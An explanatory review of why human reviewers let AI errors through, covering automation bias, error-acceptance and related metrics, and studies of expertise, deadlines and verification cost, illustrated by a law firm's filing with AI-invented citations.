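# Expertise, time pressure and verification cost: who lets AI errors through, and when

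## How an AI error reaches finished work and how experiments measure it

Error propagation occurs when an AI system's mistake ends up in a person's final decision or work product. AI systems draft court filings, suggest diagnoses, grade essays and label data, and in most of these jobs someone must review the output before anyone relies on it. Researchers have three main explanations for why reviewers let some mistakes through. Reviewers may not know enough to recognise the mistake. They may know enough but decide that checking isn't worth the time and effort. Or they may defer to the machine despite contrary evidence, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. These explanations point to different remedies. Better training does little for reviewers who don't check the output, for example, and those who wouldn't recognise the mistake anyway gain little from extra time.

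A recent legal case had most of these elements. On 9 April 2026, the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the federal bankruptcy court in Manhattan, in a case about the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group. Nine days later, Andrew Dietderich, a partner at the firm, wrote to the judge that the motion contained AI "hallucinations", meaning citations and quotations that the software had made up (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). The corrections covered around three dozen errors, some of them apparently invented passages from real cases, according to The Star's *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026). The firm trains its lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything", but the people who prepared the motion did not follow its AI policies, and a second review also missed the invented citations (Insurance Journal, 2026). Lawyers at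 an opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the mistakes, and Sullivan & Cromwell filed a corrected version.

### Four steps and a formula

An error like this one reaches finished work when a person does not check the AI's output, checks it but misses the error, or notices the error but does not correct it. In the Sullivan & Cromwell case, the drafting lawyers seem not to have checked. It is harder to tell from outside what happened in the second review. The reviewer may never have looked up the citations, or may have confirmed that a case existed without reading far enough to find that it did not contain the quoted passage.

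Sometimes a whole organisation skips the check. Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, described one such failure in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026). A West Midlands Police report on the risks of a football match mentioned an earlier fixture that never took place. One interviewee told the inspectors that the fixture came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI tool. The force did not put all of the report's material through its intelligence unit, so it did not properly validate everything, but the report still had approval from the most senior level.

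The steps combine into a simple formula:

share of errors that pass = 1 − (chance of checking × chance of noticing × chance of correcting)

The chance of noticing applies only to errors that somebody checks, and the chance of correcting applies only to errors that somebody notices, so the formula does not assume that the steps are independent. A "check" here means any look that could reveal the error, including an expert's glance.

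An invented example shows how losses at each step add up. Suppose reviewers check 60% of 100 AI errors, notice 70% of those they check, and correct 90% of those they notice. They then check 60, notice 42 and correct about 38, so 62 errors reach the finished work, even though no single step looks especially bad. A second reviewer working at the same rates would reduce the 62 to about 39. But a second reviewer who assumes that a colleague has already looked things up will check far less than 60%.

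Expertise should mainly affect whether people notice an error. For example, a pharmacist can recognise that a dose is too high when a layperson may not. If expertise raises the chance of noticing from 70% to 90%, the share of errors that reach finished work falls from 62% to 51%. Expertise can also affect the steps before and after noticing. Experts know where to look and what the right answer should be, but confident experts may feel less need to look at all.

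Time pressure should act first on checking, and then on noticing, since a hurried check is a worse one. If a deadline cuts checking from 60% to 30% and changes nothing else, 81% of errors pass. Verification cost, the time, effort or money needed to find out whether an output is right, also affects the decision to check. Correction cost, the effort needed to fix an output known to be wrong, affects the last step. If correction falls from 90% to 50% while checking stays at 60%, 79% of errors pass. Correction cost may also affect earlier steps, because a reviewer who expects a tedious repair may look less hard for errors.

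Because the formula multiplies the steps, the value of improving one depends on the others. If reviewers check 60% of the time, raising the rate at which they notice errors from 70% to 90% stops about 11 more errors in every 100. If they check 30% of the time, the same improvement stops only about 5. An organisation could therefore hire better reviewers and see little benefit from their knowledge if a tight deadline makes them check less often.

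Deference can let an error through at more than one stage. A deferential reviewer may skip the check, or may see that the evidence conflicts with the AI's answer and still side with the AI. Some people also look at all the information they need and still follow a wrong recommendation. Human factors researchers call this "looking but not seeing" (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*). A record of which pages a reviewer opened therefore shows that a check took place but is weak evidence of its quality.

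### From flight simulators to planted errors

The study of automation bias began in aviation. In a 1992 simulation of an engine fire, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Of the pilots with the automated checklist, 75% did so, compared with 25% of those with a traditional one. The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues later defined automation bias as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software). They distinguished omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, from commission errors, in which people follow a wrong instruction. Linda Skitka and her colleagues suggested that this bias arises because automated cues seem to make people less likely to put effort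 into seeking other information (cited in *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease medicine). Medical researchers took up the subject later, as software began to read electrocardiograms and screen prescriptions.

In the simulator, researchers had a list of which outputs were wrong, which is rarely available in ordinary work. In a real office, the known errors are mostly the ones somebody caught, and nobody can count the rest. Experimenters get round this by deliberately putting mistakes, called seeded errors, into an output and counting how many go uncaught.

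Lyell and colleagues asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe medicines for nine imaginary patients on a mock hospital system. Each patient's list contained one medicine that was dangerous for that patient. A pharmacist rated the danger as potentially lethal in one case, serious in five and significant in three. For some patients the system gave no alerts, and the students knew this. For others it gave a correct alert. For the rest it gave no alert about the dangerous medicine and a false alert about a safe one. Every student worked under all three conditions, so differences between students could not explain the results. The students could consult a standard drug reference throughout, and the researchers had told them that the alerts were very accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check.

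Those mistakes came from a simulated AI whose output the researchers had decided in advance. Many studies of AI use this method, called a "Wizard of Oz" design. It lets experimenters choose how often the AI errs, on which cases and in what order. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used it for a data-labelling task. In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, which established the system's credibility, and then forty more, of which twelve were wrong.

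That control also makes the setting less realistic. The review *Augmentation or erosion* warns that figures from the mammography experiment do not carry over directly to practice, since the radiologists responded to a supposed AI product and not to a tool in real use. Twelve errors in forty cases is also a high rate. A reviewer who sees an error in every third or fourth case has more reason to be suspicious, and more practice at finding errors, than one who sees an error once a month.

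### What the measures count

The most direct measure is the *error acceptance rate*:

error acceptance rate = wrong outputs that people leave standing or adopt ÷ all wrong outputs they see

If a reviewer sees 20 wrong outputs and lets 9 through, the rate is 45%. This is the same quantity as the share of errors that pass in the step formula, but the experimenter observes only the final outcome. A rate of 45% can come from a reviewer who checks every output and misses nearly half the errors, or from one who checks only 60% of the outputs and catches nearly every error in them.

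The opposite mistake is *false rejection*, overruling an output that was correct:

false rejection rate = correct outputs that people overrule ÷ all correct outputs they see

A reviewer who changes 8 out of 80 correct outputs has a rate of 10%.

The error acceptance rate is only meaningful alongside the false rejection rate. Suppose two reviewers, Anna and Ben, each see 100 outputs, 20 wrong and 80 correct. Anna accepts 10 of the wrong outputs and Ben accepts 5, so Ben's error acceptance rate is 25%, half of Anna's 50%. But Ben also rejects 60 of the 80 correct outputs, while Anna rejects only 4. Ben therefore rejects 75% of both the wrong and the correct outputs, as he would on average if he rejected that share at random. Anna rejects 50% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the correct ones, so she can tell them apart.

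Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, measures that ability. The index d′ ("d-prime") is z(share of wrong outputs rejected) − z(share of correct outputs rejected), where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. For Anna that is z(0.50) − z(0.05), or about 1.6. For Ben it is z(0.75) − z(0.75), or 0. A warning label or training course that made Anna review like Ben would halve the errors that get through but make her review worthless. Beck and colleagues therefore counted the two failures separately, as "undercorrection" and "overcorrection".

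Neither rate shows whether the AI caused the mistake, since the reviewer might have made the same one alone. To find that out, experimenters can ask for an answer before the advice and again after it. A *negative consultation* is a case in which a correct judgment becomes wrong after wrong AI advice, and Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, proposed it as the way to measure automation bias in medicine:

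negative consultation rate = judgments that go from right to wrong after wrong advice ÷ judgments counted

The rate at which wrong AI advice turns right answers into wrong ones depends on which cases are counted. Suppose a doctor judges 100 cases and gets wrong advice on 25 of them. The doctor was right at first in 20 of those 25, and switches to the wrong answer in 6 of those 20. The rate is 6% of all cases, 24% of the cases with wrong advice, or 30% of the cases in which a switch from right to wrong was possible. A small published percentage may therefore reflect a strong effect of wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of about 7% in an experiment with pathologists, near the 6% to 11% of earlier medical studies. Some switches would happen even without AI, because people who judge the same case twice do not always give the same answer.

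Where the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves. The *weight of advice* is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Experiments can measure how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the AI's, as a weight from 0 (the person ignored the advice) to 1 (the person adopted it fully). A pathologist who first estimates that 40% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of 0.5. People typically move about 30% of the way, according to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, though general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI moved about 54%.

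The ratio is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and it can become very large when the two are close. A person who starts at 40, sees advice of 41 and answers 43 gets a weight of 3. A person who moves away from the advice gets a negative weight. Many researchers clip such values to the range from 0 to 1, which can distort the average. An alternative formula divides the size of the person's move by the sum of that move and the distance still left to the advice. This always gives a value between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show whether the person moved toward the advice or away from it. Someone who starts at 40, sees advice of 60 and moves to 20 scores 0.33, the same as someone who moves a third of the way toward the advice.

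Weight of advice measures how much advice influences a person's estimate. A high weight is not a fault in itself, because moving halfway toward the advice is usually sensible when it is well meant and independent of one's own estimate. The measure is evidence about errors only when the experimenter knows that the advice was wrong.

### Wrong advice compared with what?

The prescribing experiment shows how much the size of an effect can depend on the comparison. Students missed the dangerous medicine in 49.1% of cases with no alerts, 8.3% with correct alerts and 77.8% with the faulty system. The faulty system therefore raised the rate of missed errors by 69.5 percentage points compared with correct alerts, but by 28.7 points compared with no alerts.

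Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The gap of 69.5 points measures how strongly the students' decisions followed the system, and it includes the help they lost when the system stopped working. The gap of 28.7 points measures the harm compared with a student who works alone. Nearly half of the dangerous prescriptions would have gone through without any advice. Only the comparison with no advice can support the claim that AI makes people perform worse than they otherwise would. Using the larger figure instead makes automation bias look more than twice as strong.

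The choice of comparison does not always matter this much. Students dropped the safe medicine in 64.3% of cases after a false alarm, 7.4% with no alerts and 5.3% with a correctly working system. The gap is therefore 57 points when compared with no alerts and 59 when compared with the correct system. People seldom reject a safe medicine unprompted, so correct software has almost nothing to improve. The two comparisons differ more when the task is hard and good advice helps a great deal, which is where organisations most want to use AI.

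In pooled medical research the effect was smaller, with wrong decision support raising the risk of a wrong clinical judgment by 26%. Rosbach and colleagues credit this estimate to Lyell and Coiera's review, *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017), but it comes from an earlier review by Goddard and colleagues, which covered 74 studies. The increase is relative, so if doctors working alone got 20 cases in 100 wrong, wrong support would bring that to about 25. The prescribing students' relative increase was 58%, from 49.1 to 77.8. The pooled estimate also covers very different tasks and systems, most of them older than current AI. Lyell and Coiera complained that studies reported automation bias inconsistently and that few tested it statistically against a control condition.

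### Showing that a condition matters

Expertise, time pressure and verification cost are all candidate *moderators*, which are conditions that make an effect stronger or weaker. Here, the effect is how a wrong AI output changes the final work. A difference in error rates alone does not show moderation. Suppose that wrong advice raises novices' error rate from 30% to 60%, and experts' from 10% to 40%. Experts make fewer mistakes with or without the wrong advice, but both rates rise by 30 percentage points, so expertise does not moderate the effect. If the experts' rate rose only from 10% to 25%, an increase of 15 points, expertise would moderate the effect.

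The evidence for a moderator is a difference between two differences, which statisticians call an interaction. Researchers have to test the interaction directly. Finding a statistically significant effect among novices but not among experts is not enough, because the study may have included too few experts to detect one.

Detecting an interaction takes many participants. If the last example had 50 people in each of four groups (novices and experts, with and without wrong advice), each making one judgment, the average effect of wrong advice would be 22.5 points with a standard error (the typical size of chance variation) of about 6, so the experiment would very probably detect it. The interaction would be 15 points with a standard error of about 12, and chance alone could easily produce an interaction that large. To have an 80% probability of detecting it, the experiment would need about 1,000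 people instead of 200. Having each person make several judgments helps but does not remove the problem.

Whether experts or novices appear more affected also depends on the scale. In the same example, wrong advice doubles the novices' mistakes and multiplies the experts' by two and a half, so the experts' increase is larger as a ratio, although it is smaller in percentage points. Both scales are valid, but a paper that reports only one may give readers an incomplete account.

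Null results also need careful reading, because a small experiment can miss a real difference. Lyell and colleagues concluded that case complexity had no impact on automation bias. In their experiment, faulty alerts increased missed errors by 33.3 percentage points in simple cases and 26.7 in complex ones. They had chosen their sample of 120 to detect a difference of 25 points or more between faulty alerts and no alerts. That sample is too small to establish whether a gap of under 7 points is real. Beck and colleagues, by contrast, calculated that they needed at least 2,750 people for their labelling task. Most experiments with doctors or other specialists have a few dozen participants.

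## The case that a reviewer's knowledge decides which errors get through

To reject a wrong answer, a reviewer needs something to compare it with, such as their own answer or enough familiarity with similar cases to see that this one looks odd. A radiologist who has read thousands of mammograms may notice the irregular edge of a lump that the AI called harmless. A first-year trainee can study the same image for ten minutes and find no reason to disagree. On this view, AI errors get through mainly because reviewers have no independent standard to check them against. Extra time and stronger incentives would then do little for novices, because they learn no more from a second look at something they can't interpret. A reference book helps only if the reviewer already suspects a particular detail, because otherwise they don't know what to look up.

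The view also implies that a novice who accepts a wrong output may be acting sensibly. Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and a novice 60%, and that their mistakes are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. The AI is right and the novice wrong in 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of cases, and the reverse is true in 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%, so the AI is right in 32 of every 44 disagreements, or 73%. A novice who knows only these rates should side with the AI every time, and will then accept all of its errors. For an expert who is right 90% of the time, the corresponding figures are 8% and 18%, so the expert is right in 69% of disagreements and should overrule the AI. In practice people are surer of some cases than of others, so even a weak reviewer sometimes has good reason to overrule the AI, though knowing which cases to be sure of is part of expertise.

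### The theory of technology dominance

Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton, who study accounting and information systems, turned this idea into a theory in 1998. In the 1980s the large professional services firms had promoted expert systems, programs that store specialists' knowledge, to cut labour costs and share expertise. A decade later the same firms had nearly abandoned them, and Arnold and Sutton wanted to know why. Their theory of technology dominance has eight propositions, which *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) restates and expands.

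Four of the propositions concern reliance, which means considering how the system works and what it outputs when making one's own decision. Among people with low to moderate experience, reliance falls as experience grows. Experienced people also rely on a system, but mostly when the task is complex, they know the system well, and it seems to reason as an expert would. Two more propositions concern how reliance affects decisions. When the system contains more expertise than its users have, the least expert users run the greatest risk of a bad decision. When the system's expertise matches the user's, reliance improves decisions, much as talking to a good colleague would. The last two predict that long use of such systems erodes individual skill and slows the growth of a profession's knowledge.

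In this account, novices often have to gather and interpret the facts the system needs, so their own mistakes can produce a bad output. They also lack the knowledge to judge whether the output is reasonable.

Sutton and colleagues cite support from several professions. In tax work, some system prompts led novices to make harmful decisions, while more experienced people considered the prompts without overreacting. Arnold and colleagues (2004) found that a system for insolvency cases increased novices' decision biases, but experts used its advice to reduce theirs. Williams (2020) found strong support for the reliance propositions in more than 100,000 credit risk assessments.

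Some other results fit less well. Seow (2011) asked novices to find weaknesses in a company's internal controls. Those whose system led them through a fixed list missed more of the weaknesses that weren't on the list than those who had to explore for themselves. Both groups were novices, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain the difference. Goddard and colleagues (2014) found that physicians gave up their own diagnosis when the system did not offer it, and in 5.2% of all cases the abandoned diagnosis was correct. The more experienced physicians did this less, but anyone who gave up a correct diagnosis already had an answer to check the output against and didn't use it.

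Experts may rely less on a system simply because they distrust it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that novices tend to follow even poor advice, while experts tend to discount even good advice. Lower reliance is therefore not enough to support the knowledge view, which requires evidence that experts reject more of the wrong outputs without rejecting more of the correct ones.

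### Experience and wrong advice in medical imaging

The best-known evidence is the experiment in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Radiologists rated each image on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings that guides follow-up care. When the supposed AI suggested the correct category, inexperienced radiologists chose it 79.7% of the time, moderately experienced ones 81.3% and very experienced ones 82.3%. When the suggestion was wrong, they still chose the correct category 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5% of the time, respectively.

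When the suggestion was correct, a reader who gave the wrong category must have overruled it. This happened close to 20% of the time at every level of experience. The inexperienced readers abandoned correct suggestions about as often (20.3%) as they found the right category when the suggestion was wrong (19.8%). They may have been a little better at spotting errors than this implies, since a reader can reject one wrong category and pick another. The very experienced readers abandoned 17.7% of correct suggestions and found the right category against 45.5% of wrong ones, so they could to some extent tell good suggestions from bad, which supports the knowledge view.

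This evidence comes from very few people, though. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the study had 11 inexperienced, 11 moderately experienced and 5 very experienced readers. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the moderately experienced group was only 5 percentage points more accurate than the inexperienced group, while the very experienced group was 21 points more accurate than the moderately experienced one. Most of the apparent benefit of experience therefore comes from five radiologists, who had more than 15 years of practice on average. Even they got more than half of these cases wrong, which surprised Dratsch.

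A larger problem is that every reading came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how well the groups would have done without one. The very experienced may have been better radiologists but no more resistant to bad advice than the beginners.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) included the missing comparison. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries, on 20 scans. Each read every scan twice, once with a commercial AI program and once without, at least four weeks apart. Ten of the scans had a false alarm that the program itself had produced. The radiologists rated each stretch of artery from 1 (aneurysm certainly absent) to 4 (certainly present).

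Inexperienced readers gave a rating of 1 to 19 of the 30 falsely flagged spots (63.3%) without AI, but to only 7 (23.3%) with it. Among moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Among very experienced readers, it stayed at 63.3%. The false alarms also led inexperienced readers to recommend a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of the 30 spots, up from 9 without AI, while the number fell from 8 to 6 among very experienced readers.

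A move from 1 to 2 on this scale changes "certainly absent" into "likely absent", so the fall of 40 points overstates how many false aneurysms the beginners reported. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 0.81 to 0.66, but with so few cases this difference was not statistically significant. The AI also helped them find all of the real aneurysms, up from 69% without it.

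Without AI, the beginners had cleared the falsely flagged spots exactly as often as the specialists. They seem to have given up right answers when the program disagreed, which looks more like deference than ignorance, but the ratings alone can't settle which it was. A specialist who rates an aneurysm "certainly absent" may have seen a looping vessel and recognised it as harmless, while a beginner who gives the same rating may not have noticed anything there. Once the program marks the loop, the beginner has to decide whether it is an aneurysm, and only then does the missing knowledge matter. Half of the false alarms were vessel loops, and the rest were other normal features of the arteries.

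Knowledgeable readers did not always correct the errors they noticed, either. Some of the more experienced readers told the researchers that in real practice they might order a follow-up for an AI finding they thought improbable, to avoid legal trouble.

### Students, residents and wrong answers

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. Each participant saw three X-ray examinations of the arm or hand, drawn from a pool of 21, and said whether anything was wrong. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, followed by the AI's verdict and stated confidence. The AI was right on 12 of the 21.

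When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points from their unaided level, and the qualified radiographers' by 4.3. When it was right, the students gained 13.0 points and the radiographers 14.7. Because the radiographers benefited from good advice as much as the students did, general distrust of the AI does not explain their smaller loss. Students also said more often than radiographers that the AI's verdict had changed their minds (32.7% against 19.3%).

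These differences are fragile. The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly under any condition. The percentages are averages across examinations, and pooling all the decisions instead gives losses from wrong advice of about 6 points for students and 4 for radiographers. The unaided and final answers are also not strictly comparable, because the unaided ones concerned single images and the final ones whole examinations. About 43% of the participants used a mobile phone, and only 3% used a diagnostic workstation. A professional qualification also gave little advantage on this task. Before any AI feedback, the students were right 49.9% of the time, no better than chance, and the radiographers 57.4%.

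Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) found a much sharper contrast in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. They gave 20 radiology residents 15 fictional breast cases, described in text without images, that ChatGPT had written and two radiologists had checked. Each case included an AI estimate of cancer risk that either matched the experts' opinion or was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. Ten residents were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging.

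Early-stage residents chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening, in 77.3% of cases when the AI's estimate was correct and 45.3% when it was wrong. Advanced residents did so in 90.7% and 89.3%. Residents also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. Advanced residents gave correct estimates a median of 5 and wrong ones a median of 1, whereas early-stage residents gave them 4 and 3. These ratings come closer than the accuracy scores to showing that residents used the independent standard, because they record whether residents noticed a problem with the estimate.

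This experiment had no condition without AI, so it shares the weakness of the mammography study. Even with correct estimates, the early-stage residents put only 44% of the malignant cases in the right BI-RADS group, so some of their failures with wrong estimates probably had little to do with the AI. Lack of knowledge also doesn't explain every failure, because when the estimate was wrong but residents had identified the right category, they still chose a next step that followed the AI 19.4% of the time.

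### Years of experience and measured skill

All four experiments grouped readers by career stage, a certificate or a completed rotation, rather than by how well they did the task.

| Study | Readers per level, least experienced first | What defined the levels | Readings without AI | Result when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 11, 11, 5 | Experience | No | 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5% correct |
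| Kim and colleagues | 3, 3, 3 | Training and certification | Yes, in a separate session | "Certainly absent" ratings fell by 40, 13 and 0 points |
| Rainey and colleagues | 54, 40 | Student or qualified | Yes, just before the AI feedback | Accuracy fell by 9.6 and 4.3 points |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | 10, 10 | Year of training and breast rotation | No | 45.3% and 89.3% chose the right next step |

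Labels such as "experienced" mean different things in different studies. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) counted residents with more than six months of breast imaging as "more experienced", though none had more than a year. Kim and colleagues called readers with six to twelve months in their specialty "inexperienced".

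People labelled experts can also be no better than others at the task being tested. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. Both groups took a short training module on praising students, then judged whether a tutor's praise was effective. Without AI, the tutors were right 69.6% of the time and the Prolific participants 71.4%.

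Yet the tutors resisted wrong advice more. On the items that the AI got wrong, 51.6% of the tutors' answers were wrong without help and 66.0% were wrong when they saw the AI's label. The untrained group's error rate rose from 53.6% to 75.5%. Wrong advice therefore added about 14 percentage points to the tutors' error rate and 22 to the untrained group's. Greater knowledge can't explain the gap, since the two groups had performed alike on the same kind of item without help. The tutors may have trusted themselves more, because they also overrode many of the AI's correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy with AI was no higher than the untrained group's. If a study reported only the errors people accepted, its results would make the tutors look more expert than they were on this task.

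The largest study to measure skill directly is *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), which analysed how 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI. The effect of the AI varied widely between radiologists, but none of years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging or earlier use of AI tools reliably predicted it. The radiologists' measured error without AI was also a poor predictor. The AI's accuracy did matter, since its wrong predictions made the radiologists perform worse.

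If researchers use the same cases to measure both a radiologist's skill and the effect of AI, weak readers will seem to gain more from AI than they do. A radiologist who happens to have a bad run without AI looks unskilled, and will probably do better on the next reading whether or not the AI helps. Yu and colleagues avoided this bias by using separate sets of cases. When they deliberately used the same cases for both, they found a strong but false link between low skill and benefit from AI.

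This null result counts against the idea that AI mostly helps weaker readers and has little effect on stronger ones. It is weaker evidence against the view that a reviewer's knowledge decides which errors get through, because the study measured the overall effect of AI across right and wrong predictions together. A skilled reader who ignores more of the wrong predictions, but also gains less from the right ones, could end up with the same overall benefit as a weaker reader. All the participants were also radiologists, so the study included nobody as inexperienced as a student. A proper test would first measure each person's skill on separate cases, then check whether it predicts which wrong outputs they accept.

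### Which errors should separate experts from novices

If knowledge is what stops errors, its effect should depend on the kind of error. An AI-written hospital letter might spell the patient's name two ways, list a common drug at ten times the correct dose, and report a blood test result that is wrong but entirely plausible. Any careful reader can spot the two spellings. A pharmacist will notice the dose, but most laypeople won't. Neither can detect the wrong test result without checking the laboratory record.

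The knowledge view therefore predicts a wide gap between experts and novices for the dose and a narrow one for the name and the test result. An experiment could test this by putting all three kinds of error in the same documents and comparing the gaps. If experts caught more of every kind by about the same margin, greater care or suspicion would explain the result better than specialist knowledge. The view also predicts that experts lose their advantage outside their own field.

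The imaging experiments can't test this, because each used errors that take medical knowledge to recognise. By contrast, anyone with access to a case database could have discovered the false citations in Sullivan & Cromwell's court filing by looking them up, although legal training might make a reader suspicious of a quotation that sounds too convenient. The firm had plenty of legal knowledge, but the errors still reached the judge.

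## The case that people check only when checking is worth its cost

On the cost-benefit view, reviewers let through errors like Sullivan & Cromwell's false citations because checking takes time and effort they could spend on something else. They check an output only if they expect the benefit to outweigh that time and effort.

### The checking rule

A check saves something only if the output is wrong and the check finds the error. A reviewer who weighs costs against benefits will therefore check when

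chance the AI is wrong × chance a check finds the error × loss if the error passes > verification cost

Suppose the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, a check finds 80% of errors, and each missed error adds 50 minutes to the reviewer's later work. A check then saves an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 50 = 4 minutes, so the reviewer should check every output if a check takes 3 minutes and none if it takes 5.

This rule should subtract correction time from the loss, since a reviewer who finds an error still has to fix it. If the fix takes 20 minutes, finding the error saves only 30 minutes, and the check is worth 2.4 minutes, so a 3-minute check is no longer worthwhile.

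Expertise affects both how much a check is worth and how long it takes. An expert may find 80% of errors in 3 minutes, while a novice finds 20% in 10 minutes. For the novice, the check is worth 1 minute but takes 10, so skipping it is sensible. The knowledge view also predicts that this novice will accept most errors. To tell the two views apart, an experiment has to change the stakes, or the time or effort that checking takes, while people's knowledge stays the same.

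### What happens when the AI makes fewer mistakes

If the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the same check saves an average of only 0.01 × 0.8 × 50 = 0.4 minutes. The check takes 3 minutes, so the reviewer stops doing it. At the 10% rate, 100 outputs contained ten errors, and the reviewer caught eight. At the 1% rate, they contain one, which the reviewer accepts. The finished work now has one error instead of two, but the error acceptance rate has risen from 20% to 100%.

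A better AI can leave more errors in the finished work. Suppose a check takes 3 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and each missed error loses the reviewer 50 minutes. Checking then saves time only if the AI's error rate is above 3 ÷ (0.8 × 50) = 7.5%. With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, the reviewer accepts everything and five errors per 100 outputs get through, compared with two when the AI is wrong 10% of the time and the reviewer checks everything. The reviewer still loses less time with the better AI, because five missed errors take up 250 minutes, while checking 100 outputs and missing two errors takes up 400.

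Most reviewers can also choose how long to look. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this choice with a formula from search theory, in which the chance that an error remains hidden shrinks exponentially with the time spent checking. In one of his examples, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 to repair, and 600 minutes are lost if it is missed. The reviewer should stop when the share of outputs with an undetected error has fallen to 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or 0.85%. That takes about 12 minutes per output if the AI is wrong 10% of the time and about 4 minutes if it is wrong 2% of the time. If the AI is wrong less than 0.85% of the time, checking takes more time than it saves on average.

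In this model, the same 0.85% of outputs go out with an error whether the AI is wrong 10% or 2% of the time. The more accurate AI saves the reviewer 8 minutes per output, but the reviewer lets through about 42% of its errors, compared with about 8% for the less accurate AI. The result is only approximate if errors are easier or harder to find than the formula assumes, but the reviewer still has an incentive to check less as errors become rarer.

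### Deadlines and second reviewers

The verification cost is the number of minutes a check takes multiplied by the value of each minute, which rises under a deadline. Suppose a check takes 3 minutes and saves 4 minutes. If the reviewer has time to spare, the check's cost is 3 minutes, so it is worth doing. If the reviewer has more work than time, and each minute spent elsewhere would save 2 minutes, the cost rises to 6 minutes and the reviewer should skip the check.

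If people check only when checking is worth the time, they should drop the least valuable checks first when they face a deadline. A reviewer with time to check five of twenty outputs would choose the five where checking is most valuable per minute, and would rarely skip checks that take a few seconds. If experiments found that people under deadlines dropped valuable and worthless checks alike, the theory would describe their behavior poorly.

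Very tight deadlines can also leave people too little time to do the work themselves. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task alone, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and verify the result. When they limit the worker's time, some workers who would have done the task themselves no longer can. Those who are bad at verifying then hand it to the AI and accept the result without checking it.

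A second reviewer also gives the first less reason to check. If a colleague will catch 80% of whatever the first reviewer misses, the first reviewer's expected loss from an error falls from 50 to 10, and the value of the check falls from 4 to 0.8. The colleague may reason the same way about the first reviewer. If so, both skip a 3-minute check that either would have made alone, and every error gets through.

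### The maze experiments

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023, first posted in 2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues brought the cost-benefit argument to the study of AI advice and tested it on 731 people. They wanted to explain why people in earlier experiments had accepted about as many wrong answers with explanations as without them, when explanations ought to help people notice an AI's mistakes. Some researchers concluded that any explanation makes people trust the AI more. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that the explanations had not made checking any easier.

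Their participants, recruited online, had to decide which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had scored alone in pilot tests. In some conditions it also highlighted its path through the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so participants could check the answer by following the path instead of solving the maze. The paper's main measure, which it calls overreliance, is the error acceptance rate.

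In the first study, 340 people worked on mazes of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. Without explanations, they accepted more wrong suggestions in the medium mazes than in the small ones. The highlighted line made no clear difference in small or medium mazes, although the researchers had predicted that it would reduce acceptance of wrong suggestions in the medium ones. In the largest mazes, it did reduce that acceptance, and it raised overall accuracy. This fits the rule, because a small maze takes little effort to solve without the line, while in a large one following the line is much easier than finding the way out.

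The evidence that maze size made the difference is weaker than this pattern suggests. In the largest mazes, the estimated benefit of the line was 1.7 on the statistical model's scale, where 0 means no effect, with a 95% credible interval (a range that probably contains the true value) from 0.9 to 2.8. The estimate was 0.9 in medium mazes (−0.3 to 2.1) and 0.2 in small ones (−1.7 to 2.2). These intervals overlap so much that the line may have helped about equally at every size.

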